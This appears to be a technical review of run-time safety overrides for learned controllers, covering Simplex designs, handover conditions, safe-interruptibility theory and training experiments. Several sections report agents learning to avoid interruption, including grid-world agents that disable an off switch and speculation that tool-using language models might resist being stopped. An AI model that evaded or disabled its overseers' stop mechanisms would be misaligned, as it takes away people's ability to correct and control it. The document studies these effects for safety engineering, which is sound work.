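A dwell time that ensures stability as a strict minimum may not do so as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example with two stable linear systems. Switching between them is stable if at least 2.1 seconds pass between switches. Alternating between 1.11 seconds in one and 4.71 seconds in the other gives an average of 2.91 seconds, yet the state grows by about 10% in each cycle. The formula ln(μ)/λ is valid for averages, but it often requires slower switching than a strict minimum would.

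The theorem is difficult to apply to overrides mainly because it assumes that every controller is stable. The backup usually comes with a proof of stability, but the learned policy usually does not, and the always-accelerating policy is not stable. The theorem also requires both controllers to settle at the same target state, which they do not if the backup parks the vehicle and the policy drives it to a destination. Stability only means that the system eventually settles, so a stable system may still hit something on the way.

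Some proofs allow an unstable controller if its turns are short enough. *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (2021) handles this case by giving each unstable mode a maximum dwell time. Suppose the energy can grow at a rate of up to 0.2 per second under the policy, which never acts for more than 5 seconds at a time. A full cycle contains two switches, so with the earlier values of μ and λ each override must last more than

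(2 ln 4 + 0.2 × 5)/0.5 ≈ 7.5 seconds.

Limits on the motors and brakes may give a worst-case growth rate that holds for any policy, without an analysis of the neural network.

### Neural Simplex

Phan and colleagues developed the Neural Simplex Architecture to make the return automatic and to retrain the policy during the override. They write FSC(s, a), for forward switching condition, for the test that starts an override when action a in state s could make the system unrecoverable. Their reverse-switching condition, RSC, simulates the policy before releasing it:

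RSC(sₜ) is true if FSC(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ)) is false for every k from t to t + T,

where π is the policy, the simulation starts from the real state (s′ₜ = sₜ), and the model f supplies each next state, s′ₖ₊₁ = f(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ)). Control returns only if the policy would not trigger another override within T steps.

The braking vehicle shows how much depends on T:

| Release rule | Length of first override | Speed at release | Time until next override |
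|---|---|---|---|
| Switching test passes | 0.1 s | 9.5 m/s | 0.1 s |
| One-second timer | 1.0 s | 5 m/s | 0.1 s |
| Simulation with T = 5 | 1.8 s | 1 m/s | 0.6 s |
| Simulation with T = 20 | No release | – | – |

With T = 20, the vehicle stays parked 1.41 m from the wall. This is right when the policy would drive into the wall, but the vehicle then needs a different plan or a person's help to go further.

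A simpler version of the condition returns control when the state is more than a distance ε from the nearest state in which the policy would trigger an override. (The printed formula uses the farthest such state, which must be a mistake.) Phan and colleagues apply this idea to a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, an override starts if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. Control returns when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another override for the next four steps. The backup stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives until there is enough room, so the policy resumes from a different position.

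Phan and colleagues found that the exact values of T and ε made little difference in their experiments. The choice cannot affect safety, because the forward test runs at every step, but a poor choice can keep the system from making progress, as the braking example shows.

A policy that isn't updated during an override may repeat its mistake when it regains control in a similar state. Neural Simplex therefore retrains the policy during the override by running it in "shadow mode". At each step, the policy proposes an action that isn't sent to the motors, a simulator predicts the result, and the training algorithm updates the policy. Actions that would trigger an override receive a large penalty.

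The backup's actions never serve as training examples. In a separate experiment with a simulated pendulum, policies trained on the backup's replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Policies penalized during training for proposing unrecoverable actions proposed none.

The rover started from 10,000 random positions. Overrides occurred in 456 of these runs and provided about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers tested the policy alone from another 1,000 starting positions, before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it would have triggered an override fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the policy would have triggered fewer overrides than at the start but ran out of time more often, in 49 runs instead of 35.

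They also tried a simulated artificial pancreas, whose backup switches off the insulin pump. The original policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but after only 61 updates the retrained policy never did. The researchers had deliberately undertrained the original, so a well-trained policy would have less to gain. The rover's tests also used the same obstacles as its training. The results are good evidence that a policy can learn from its overrides in a familiar setting, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a new one.

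In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) combined Neural Simplex with a release test that needs less computation, and applied it to a small electricity grid. Their function h is positive where the backup can keep the grid safe. The learned controller regains control if h is at least as large as its present rate of change multiplied by m time steps, and if the voltages and other variables would also stay within their limits for those m steps. They call the rule a heuristic because the rate may increase after the release. A version based on the highest possible rate would guarantee m steps without an override, but might keep the backup in charge longer than necessary.

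The braking vehicle shows the risk of using the rate of change in this rule. If h is the spare distance, its rate of change during full braking is zero, so a monitor that used this rate would return control immediately. If the monitor instead used the rate under the policy's acceleration, with m = 10, it would return control at 1 m/s. The policy would then act for six steps rather than ten, because the spare distance shrinks faster as the vehicle speeds up.

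### Designs based on restarts

It is also possible to fix the length of the policy's turn in advance. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, do this to protect machines from hackers. They assume that an attacker may take over the main controller as soon as it connects to a network, and compute how long it may run before the trusted controller must take over again. Each cycle has four stages:

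1. A separate hardware timer restarts the computer, which reloads clean software from read-only memory.
2. With all outside connections off, the trusted safety controller operates the machine while another program searches for a safe time for the next restart.
3. If the search succeeds, the program sets the timer, which accepts only one setting per restart. The connections come back on and the main controller takes over.
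4. If the search fails, the safety controller stays in charge and steers the machine farther from danger until a safe time exists.

A running time δ is safe if the machine stays within its limits for δ plus the duration of the restart, even if an attacker chooses every command, and the safety controller can then return the machine to a recoverable state without breaking those limits.

Suppose the braking vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 m from the wall, and a restart takes half a second. If it accelerates at a constant 2 m/s², it can still stop before the wall as long as braking begins within 1.27 seconds. The main controller can therefore run for up to 0.77 seconds before the restart begins. If the gap is less than about 17.4 m at this speed, the main controller cannot safely run at all, so the safety controller keeps control.

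This calculation does not require trusting the main controller, so it would apply equally to a learned policy. Restarts take up more of a machine's time if it can get into danger quickly. Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system. Restarts take up almost none of the heating system's time because the temperature in a warehouse changes slowly, but they take up a larger share of an unstable aircraft's time. The guarantee does not cover false sensor signals, such as those from GPS jamming.

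Regular restarts may be unnecessary for software faults. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018), a watchdog restarts the computer only after a fault. The trusted controller must therefore choose each command so that the machine would remain safe through the current control cycle and a possible restart.

### What to restore at the handover

The switching test checks the physical state, but a policy's next action may also depend on values held in the computer's working memory. A restart erases those values, and an ordinary override can leave them describing the world as it was before the override.

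**Integrator values.** Many motor controllers have an integrator, which adds up past errors to remove a steady offset. Suppose a backup holds the parcel robot still for three seconds while the robot's speed controller has a target of 1 m/s. The accumulated error reaches 3 m. With a gain of 0.5 per second, this adds 1.5 m/s to the first command after the release, so the robot lurches forward. The usual remedy, called bumpless transfer, sets the integrator so that the first new command equals the backup's last one. The command then changes smoothly.

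**Recurrent memory.** A recurrent neural network carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step. This summary becomes out of date if the network receives no input during the override, and wrong if the network keeps running but records its own proposals as the actions taken. Feeding it the backup's actions instead corrects the record, but may produce a history unlike any in its training data. Clearing the memory avoids that mismatch, but also erases information about what the robot has already done.

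*Compensation for undefined behaviors during robot task execution by switching controllers* (2020) resets both the robot's posture and its recurrent network's internal state. When the robot's motion differs too much from the network's predictions, a conventional controller moves the robot back to its initial posture. The network has been trained to settle into a stable internal state at that posture, from which it can begin any of its subtasks. The camera image then determines which subtask it resumes.

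**Queued actions.** Even if the robot discards the commands left over from before the override, a batch that the network started computing before the release can arrive afterwards. The robot can label each batch with the time of the observation it was computed from and reject any batch whose observation predates the release.

The controller may have finished or undone part of the task during the override. If a person has already lifted the parcel onto the robot, a policy that resumes at "collect the parcel" may look for one that is no longer there. It is safer to choose the next subtask from a fresh observation than from a step counter saved before the override. Any time limit on the task also needs correcting if the clock kept running.

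These values affect the release condition too. A simulation that predicts the policy's next T steps must start with the same memory and queue as the real policy. Otherwise, the system may return control based on actions the policy will not take. Phan and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the policy observes the full state and depends on nothing else.

### Abrupt switches and gradual blends

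Even with every internal value restored, the policy and the backup may propose very different actions. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with a heart pacemaker. If one controller sets 65 beats per minute and the other 120, a sudden switch can make the patient dizzy.

Ramakrishna and colleagues replaced the switch with a weighted average of two steering controllers' outputs and tested it on a small car. One controller was a neural network and the other was a conventional lane-detection program. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights. The car left its indoor track 60% less often than with the neural network alone, and drove faster. That comparison shows the benefit of adding the second controller, but not whether blending is better than switching. The researchers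 recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate some violations of their limits.

Jäger and colleagues object that blends are hard to certify. The weight usually depends on the state, so a proof must cover every mixture that could occur. The two commands may cancel out, as at the pillar, or bring the system to rest somewhere neither controller alone would have stopped it. A designer can reduce the risk by giving the backup more weight earlier, but the policy then has less influence.

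In the braking-vehicle example, if control passes from the policy to the backup in an even ramp over one second, the vehicle is still travelling at 8.5 m/s when full braking begins. Starting the ramp at 11.41 m leads to a collision at about 7.5 m/s. The ramp would have to start at about 17 m for the vehicle to stop in time, even without a margin for the interval between checks.

The objection is weaker for the return to the policy, because the vehicle then has room to spare. The original safety proof still applies if the monitor keeps checking at every step whether the backup could recover from the worst possible action, and gives the backup full control as soon as it could not. This check covers any mixture of braking and acceleration. The system can therefore switch to the override abruptly and return control gradually. The policy may still perform poorly during the blend, since its training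 data are unlikely to include a vehicle that carries out only part of each command.

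## Theory of what an agent learns from being overridden

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trying actions and observing rewards. Each step adds the state, action, reward and next state to its training data. An override replaces the action, so it also changes the reward and the states that follow. The agent may then learn about the controller as well as its task.

Suppose nurses often stop the parcel robot in a short corridor past a ward. The hospital still wants it to use that corridor, but the robot may learn to take a longer route or to avoid anyone who could press its stop button. Whether it does depends largely on the learning algorithm.

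### Learning from the best action or the actual one

Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. Two classic algorithms differ only in that target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually carries out next.

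Suppose that in the short corridor, driving on has a value of 0.9 and stopping 0.5. The robot turns into the corridor and a nurse stops it. With γ = 1 and no immediate reward, the target for the turn is 0.9 under Q-learning and 0.5 under Sarsa. If the longer route has a value of 0.7, Sarsa will come to favour it once nurses stop the robot on more than half of its trips through the corridor, while Q-learning will keep choosing the corridor.

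### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. An attempt to fetch a box is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though fetching boxes is more important.

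They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, rather than as an event in its environment. A trigger function I gives the probability that an interruption should start, and a replacement policy π_INT supplies the actions. A third quantity, θ, limits how reliably the agent obeys. The agent then follows

θI · π_INT + (1 − θI) · π,

where π is its own policy. This policy is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every replacement policy, there is some schedule for θ that rises to 1 and under which π eventually performs as well as the best possible policy would if the interruptions stopped. The agent should therefore learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

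θ has to start below 1 because an agent that never gets to try its own actions in some state cannot learn what they are worth. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and ten steps a second, the agent would still ignore about 5% of interruption signals after a year. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. This is a serious restriction for safety overrides, since a backup controller that prevents collisions has to take over every time.

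The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and an environment where the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often.

Under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. In the counterexample, γ = 0.5, and one option gives a reward of 0.9 per step, for a total value of 1.8. The other gives 1 per step, for a total of 2, but leads through a state where an interruption makes the agent lose its next reward. If interruptions there succeed at least half the time, the second option's value falls to at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to prefer the first. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in its target from the agent's own policy, even when the controller has chosen a different action.

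They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption.

### When several agents learn together

Overriding one agent changes the environment in which the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam riding in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars are rewarded for speed and penalized for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is so close that braking could cause a crash. Bob's car can therefore learn to tailgate, because the penalty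 is smaller than the reward it would lose by being slowed down. Adam may then be afraid to brake when he needs to, such as when it snows.

An algorithm that only disregards a car's own interruptions would not help, because nobody ever overrode Bob's car. The original definition is also hard to apply, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions do not affect individual updates. The second condition means that, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update must not depend on how often interruptions occur.

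Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent observes all the others' actions and learns the value of each combination, but not if each agent sees only its own actions. The proof of this failure uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose the second already prefers 1 and explores at random 20% of the time. Without interruptions, the first agent earns a reward on 10% of the occasions when it chooses 0. If interruptions succeed 90% of the time, this falls to 1%, so the first agent learns to value choosing 0 a tenth as much.

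The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted and to discard those steps. Discarding data can introduce bias. For example, an agent trained without the steps that ended in a collision would learn that collisions never happen. The proof avoids this problem because interruptions do not depend on the outcome of the step. However, the method can waste a lot of data. With ten agents, each independently interrupted on 10% of steps, only 35% of the steps would remain.

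### A general model of modified actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning with a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy. The function can represent an override, but also a damaged motor or a policy compressed to fit on a small chip.

"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" shows that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, a repaired version of Sarsa, ignore modifications to the agent's actions and learn the best policy for an unmodified world. Ordinary Sarsa, which the paper calls Empirical Sarsa, accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. It therefore tends to avoid states where the controller will intervene, although it has no stable solution in some environments.

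Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that receive the most reward. Because they maximise the reward the agent actually receives, they can learn to avoid modifications to its actions in any way that increases that reward, including by choosing actions that do not trigger a modification.

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first makes a detour to disable the off switch. In the other, the agent earns a small reward for drinking whisky, but 90% of its later actions are replaced by random ones that mostly lead away from the goal.

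| Algorithm | Response to modification | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores it | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores it | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Adapts through later states | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Maximises actual reward | Yes | No |

Every algorithm gets one of the two tasks wrong from the designer's point of view. The designer can solve this by choosing which action to record in the training data for each task. If the data contain the action the drunk agent intended, the random movements count as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, the data should contain the action the agent carried out.

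Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The agent chose between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment modified its choices, tending to carry out whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning ignored the modification, always chose the best action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the modification nor took advantage of it. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work.

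### The policy-gradient error

A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to increase its expected reward. For a single state s, it is

Σₐ π(a|s) A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s).

The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s. The gradient of log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely.

In practice, the algorithm estimates the sum by sampling actions from the policy and averaging A∇log π, so each action counts in proportion to its probability. If a controller chooses the actions with different probabilities μ(a|s), the sample has the wrong proportions. Multiplying each term by the importance weight π(a|s)/μ(a|s) corrects them.

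Suppose the parcel robot's policy would brake with probability 0.1, but the controller makes it brake every time. The correct weight is 0.1/1 = 0.1. An algorithm that treats the forced action as the policy's own choice gives it a weight of 1, ten times the correct value.

For a sequence of forced actions, the weights multiply. If the policy would have chosen each of k actions with probability 0.1, the sequence has a weight of 0.1ᵏ, which is 0.001 for three steps and 10⁻³⁰ for a three-second override of 30 steps. The corrected algorithm learns almost nothing from such a sequence, because the policy would almost never have produced it.

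If the controller always brakes, the correction also cannot estimate what would have happened if the robot had driven on, because the data contain no such cases. If the controller instead takes over at random on half the steps, the robot drives on 45% of the time rather than 90%, so each step of driving needs a weight of 2. Thirty such steps in a row need a weight of 2^30, or about a billion, so a few rare sequences would dominate the estimate.

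Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, uses a probability ratio that compares the updated policy with its previous version. This ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, even for a forced action, so it does not correct the error. In the wildfire task, Siedler and Gemp store forced actions as ordinary PPO data.

### When the error acts as a demonstration

With a weight of 1, the update for a forced action is A∇log π(a|s). Apart from the factor A, this is the update an algorithm would use to imitate the controller. If the forced action earns more than expected, the policy learns it sooner than it would through its own exploration, but if the action earns less, the policy learns to avoid it. Safety overrides can teach a robot to avoid braking, because braking delays the robot and the collision it prevents never appears in the data.

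*Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2022) provides evidence that the error is not a reliable way to teach. It models the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing movements, as one of two controllers of the same body. The simulated tasks were moving to a target and reaching with a two-jointed arm.

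When another controller chose half the actions, a standard policy-gradient method learned worse than one that corrected for outside control. When the other controller chose every action, the standard method failed completely, even if that controller was an expert. It failed whether the training data contained the executed action or the one the learner had proposed. A likely reason is that the learner's estimate of expected reward came to match the expert's level of reward, so the expert's actions no longer seemed better than average.

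The correction increases the learning signal when the executed action is far from the learner's usual choice, which makes the method approximate Q-learning. The corrected learner succeeded at both tasks, even when the controller acted at random. Strengthening the correction term for the policy encourages imitation, and this made the learner learn faster from an expert. An explicit imitation term would therefore probably help engineers who want an override to serve as a demonstration.

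### Intervention-assisted policy gradients

Another approach leaves the forced steps out of the policy update. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, developed it for networks that route data packets. An untrained policy can let the queues grow without limit, so a simple controller known to keep them stable takes over whenever the total backlog exceeds a threshold. They prove that the gradient for the combined system is the expected value of

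(1 − I(s)) Q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s),

where I(s) is 1 during an override and 0 otherwise. Forced steps drop out because a small change to the policy would not change what the controller does there. No weight of 0.1 is necessary, because in the combined system the forced action has probability 1 both before and after the update.

The forced steps still affect learning through Q, which measures how well the policy and the controller perform together. The critic, a second network that estimates Q, trains on every step, including the forced ones.

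In simulations of four networks, with five runs each, standard PPO kept the queues stable only in the smallest network. Both intervention-assisted methods achieved a lower average backlog than the conventional controller in all four networks. The better of the two methods took about 100,000 to 300,000 steps to outperform the controller.

These results apply to the policy and its controller together. A parcel robot trained this way could learn to drive quickly towards trolleys because the controller always brakes in time, and the theorem does not show how the robot would behave without the controller.

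The formula also assumes that the trigger depends only on the state. But many safety filters respond to the proposed action, so the policy can influence whether an override happens. Dropping the forced steps would then remove useful information. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training with a safety filter, instead updates the policy using the action it proposed and the rewards that followed the filter's correction. This gives the correct gradient for the policy and filter together, but it can reward unsafe proposals that the filter corrects.

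*RECREG* (2026) trains a policy alongside a learned backup. It rejects the idea that recording the proposed action solves the problem, and changes the value target to account for safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic learn from the executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) avoids choosing between the proposed and executed actions by training the policy without overrides in a learned simulation and ignoring everything after the first unsafe step.

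### What the theorems do not cover

The guarantees for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a separate stored value for every state and action. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so an update after an override can also change its behaviour in states where nobody intervened. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that the networks may overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into. The guarantees also describe behaviour after unlimited training, so an agent could still avoid its off switch during training.

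An agent should sometimes plan for interruptions rather than ignore them. If a parcel robot is shut down at 2 a.m. every night, it should deliver its parcel before then or put it somewhere safe. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. They also assume that the designer has specified the right reward.

The theorems are least informative about large pretrained agents, such as language models that use software tools. Their training data includes text about off switches, so such a model might try to avoid being stopped even if nobody had ever overridden it. Developers often train these models with policy gradients, which the Q-learning theorem does not cover. Langlois and Everitt's experiments used tiny grid worlds, and Wigmore and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

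*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. An agent could pass every test of safe interruptibility and still resist a change to its goals.

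## Training experiments with overrides switched on

The theorems about interrupted learners do not cover neural networks, so experiments are needed to find out how overrides affect them. The most informative measurement is how well the trained policy performs once the overrides are off, because a good score with them on may come from the policy, the controller or both.

### The wildfire experiment

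Siedler and Gemp trained three simulated aircraft to fight a fire on a wooded island. Each aircraft flies at a constant speed, and its policy can only steer and drop water. The policy observes the aircraft's position and heading, whether the aircraft is carrying water, the nearest tree, whether that tree is burning, and a small camera image of the ground. All three aircraft share one neural network, which they trained with PPO for 300,000 steps in episodes of 3,000 steps each.

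The researchers rewarded putting out burning trees far more than any other action. Extinguishing a tree earned up to 1,000, while collecting water earned 0.1 and wetting an unburnt tree earned at most 0.1. Leaving the area carried a penalty of 100.

An override works as follows:

1. A controller writes an instruction. The rule-based controller fills in a fixed template that sends aircraft to their closest fire. The natural-language controller is a language model that stands in for a human commander and devises a strategy for putting out all the fires.
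2. A language model called the mediator turns the instruction into a target location for each aircraft.
3. Ordinary code steers the aircraft towards its target in place of the policy. By default, the aircraft keeps any water it is carrying.
4. The policy flies again once the aircraft reaches its target. After 300 steps, a new override can begin, whether or not the aircraft got there.
5. PPO trains on every step, with the controller's actions recorded as if the policy had chosen them. This introduces the importance-weight error.

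The printed pseudocode must contain a mistake. It starts an override whenever a countdown equals its initial value and then immediately resets the countdown to that value. A program that followed it would start a new override at every step and never return control to the learned policy.

The table shows each version's average results over ten training runs. Pharia-1 and Llama 3.1 are small language models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

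| Controller | Language model | Mean episode reward | Reward for extinguishing trees | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 238 ± 14 | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 2.7 hours |
| Rule-based | Pharia-1 | 438 ± 43 | 13.8 ± 1.4 | 3.0 hours |
| Natural-language | Pharia-1 | 372 ± 24 | 5.9 ± 0.8 | 4.0 hours |
| Rule-based | Llama 3.1 | 376 ± 22 | 15.8 ± 1.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Natural-language | Llama 3.1 | 331 ± 40 | 6.7 ± 0.8 | 5.7 hours |

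All four versions with overrides scored higher than the version without. With four, five and six aircraft, the rule-based controller also still outscored no controller. However, the two reward columns are hard to reconcile. The reward for extinguishing trees should dominate the total, but with the best controller it rose by only about 13 while the total rose by 199.

In Siedler and Gemp's results, the rule-based controller had a stronger effect than the natural-language controller for both language models and on both measures, although they write the opposite in their abstract. The rule-based controller's effect may have been stronger because it always sent aircraft to a fire, while some of the natural-language strategies printed in the appendix had aircraft wet trees ahead of the fire, which earned almost no reward.

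They also give two figures for how long the aircraft fly on their own. The figure is about 10 steps in every 300 in the discussion, but about 100 in an appendix, because an override typically lasts around 200 steps. The policy therefore flies either about 3% or about a third of the time, which greatly changes how much of the score it could account for.

The paper reports no score for the trained policies with the overrides off, so the gain may not reflect better policies. The controller usually leaves an aircraft close to a fire with its water still on board. Even a policy that had learned nothing from the overrides and dropped its water more or less at random would put out more burning trees from that position, so a good handover alone could produce a gain.

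Two further tests would separate the explanations. Flying the final policies without a controller would measure what they had learned, and adding the controller to the policies trained without one would measure how much it helps by itself. Siedler and Gemp also conclude that early interventions are especially helpful, but they used the controller throughout training in every version that had one. Stopping the overrides partway through training would test that claim.

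### Dependence on the controller

A policy depends on its controller if it performs well only while the controller is available to intervene. For example, a parcel robot might learn to drive quickly towards trolleys because its controller always brakes in time. If the controller's range sensor then fails, the robot will crash into the first trolley in its path.

A policy that depends on overrides no longer avoids danger by itself, which removes a second layer of protection. Dependence can also lead to frequent overrides, each of which may return control in a state that the policy handles badly. The safety proofs for Simplex designs still apply, because they hold for any policy.

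### The 2022 ablation study

Run-time assurance is the engineering term for monitors that override an unsafe controller. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 small neural networks for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes or changes one part of a system at a time to find out what each part contributes.

The tasks were to keep a pendulum upright and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. On the way, it must obey a speed limit that falls from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The controller takes over or corrects the thrust when the spacecraft is about to break the limit.

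The researchers compared five ways of training:

- **No controller:** the policy learns from the task reward alone.
- **No controller, with a penalty:** the policy loses reward whenever it breaks a safety rule.
- **Controller, no penalty:** the controller intervenes, but the training data record the action the policy proposed.
- **Controller, with a penalty:** the policy also loses reward whenever the controller intervenes.
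- **Controller, executed action recorded:** the training data contain the controller's action instead of the policy's.

For each variant, the researchers trained ten policies from different random seeds, then ran each final policy 100 times with the controller on and 100 times with it off. They planned to add Neural Simplex but left it for later work. The table shows how often policies trained with PPO docked successfully. The controller used for these results was a Simplex design that simulates its backup to decide when to switch.

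| Training | 2D, on | 2D, off | 3D, on | 3D, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 73% | 27% | 35% | 27% |
| No controller, with a penalty | 91% | 93% | 81% | 79% |
| Controller, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 50% | 44% |
| Controller, with a penalty | 73% | 46% | 89% | 92% |
| Controller, executed action recorded | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

In two dimensions, policies trained with the controller and no penalty fell from 92% to 34% when the researchers switched it off. Policies that had never encountered the controller in training fell almost as much, from 73% to 27% (first row of the table). This complicates the interpretation of Hamilton and colleagues, who call the first drop a learned dependence and argue that it can arise only if a policy trains with the controller.

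The controller seems to help any policy that ignores the speed limit, regardless of how the policy was trained. The policies that weren't penalised for breaking the limit had no reason to learn it, whether or not they trained with a controller. Policies that were penalised for violations and trained without a controller docked unaided in 93% of runs.

A difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between two rows may be due to chance. The researchers trained a new set of policies without a controller for each of the four types of controller they tested. These policies should have been equally good, but their unaided success rate in two dimensions varied from 20% to 47%.

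The pendulum experiments give clearer evidence that overrides can damage learning. PPO policies trained without a controller kept the pendulum within its limits for the full 200 steps in every run. Policies trained on the actions the controller executed also lasted 200 steps with the controller on, but averaged 65 steps with it off.

Siedler and Gemp recorded actions in the same way. Their controller may give better examples to learn from, since it flies towards fires, whereas the docking controller only prevents speeding. The pendulum result is still a good reason to test their policies with the overrides off.

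A policy can depend on the controller even if its success rate barely changes without it. Two-dimensional policies trained without the penalty, using a Simplex controller with a precomputed safe set, docked in 85% of runs with the controller on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a speed limit on 155 steps of an average 230-step run, while policies trained with the penalty did so on about 1 step in 565.

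Penalising interventions usually reduced dependence but did not always remove it. In the table, it raised the unaided success rate from 44% to 92% in three dimensions, but only from 34% to 46% in two. The penalty may have been too small, at 0.001 per step of intervention compared with a reward of 1 for a successful docking. The two-dimensional policies triggered an average of 108 interventions per run, which reduced the total reward by only 0.11. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

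The type of controller mattered too. With a barrier-function filter, a precomputed safe set and no penalty, success in two dimensions fell from 96% to 23% when the researchers switched the filter off. With a penalty, it fell from 93% to 80%. They suggest that Simplex controllers cause less dependence because they intervene only at the last moment, so the policy explores more of the task and gains more varied experience than it would with a filter that corrects it earlier.

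They concluded that training with penalties for violations and no controller gave the most consistently good policies. If training itself has to be safe, as on a real machine, they recommended a controller with a penalty for interventions.

### A much larger penalty

In *Learning When to Act* (May 2026), Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it, up to 0.4 seconds. Holding a command longer reduces sensing, computing and communication, but allows errors to grow. They penalized every override by 100.

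The main tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and hovering a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Before each command, the controller predicts the tilt at the end of the chosen interval. If the predicted tilt is too large, a conventional backup acts for the shortest permitted interval, 0.04 or 0.05 seconds. The policy's observation includes a flag that shows whether the controller intervened on the previous step.

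A step without an override could earn at most 18, including the largest bonus for long intervals, so one override cancelled the reward from more than five perfect steps. The policies trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored past steps, ended up triggering no overrides on any of the three tasks. They would therefore have performed the same without the controller from the starting positions in the tests.

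With a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, a large penalty was not always enough to keep overrides rare. At the end of training, some DQN policies still triggered overrides on 12% to 16% of steps on average, with large differences between training runs. The best policies saved during training did much better. For the pole on a cart, they triggered overrides on 0.04% of steps, compared with 12% for the final policies.

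Haroon and colleagues then trained DQN policies without the controller or its penalty. The average interval between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for the pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for the drone. They removed the override and the penalty together, so this comparison cannot show which of them helped.

In another comparison, removing the override but keeping an adjustable penalty shortened the intervals by 21% to 52%, and the drone exceeded its tilt threshold on 35% of steps. This suggests that the override itself helped the policies learn. But on a harder task, a drone moving in three dimensions, SAC did as well with only the adjustable penalty as with the override.

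The harder task was also unusual because its backup controller was unsound. In the simplified model used to check it, the controller held each command so long that errors could grow by about 19% per update. The trained policy triggered no overrides in the tests, so its results did not depend on this controller.

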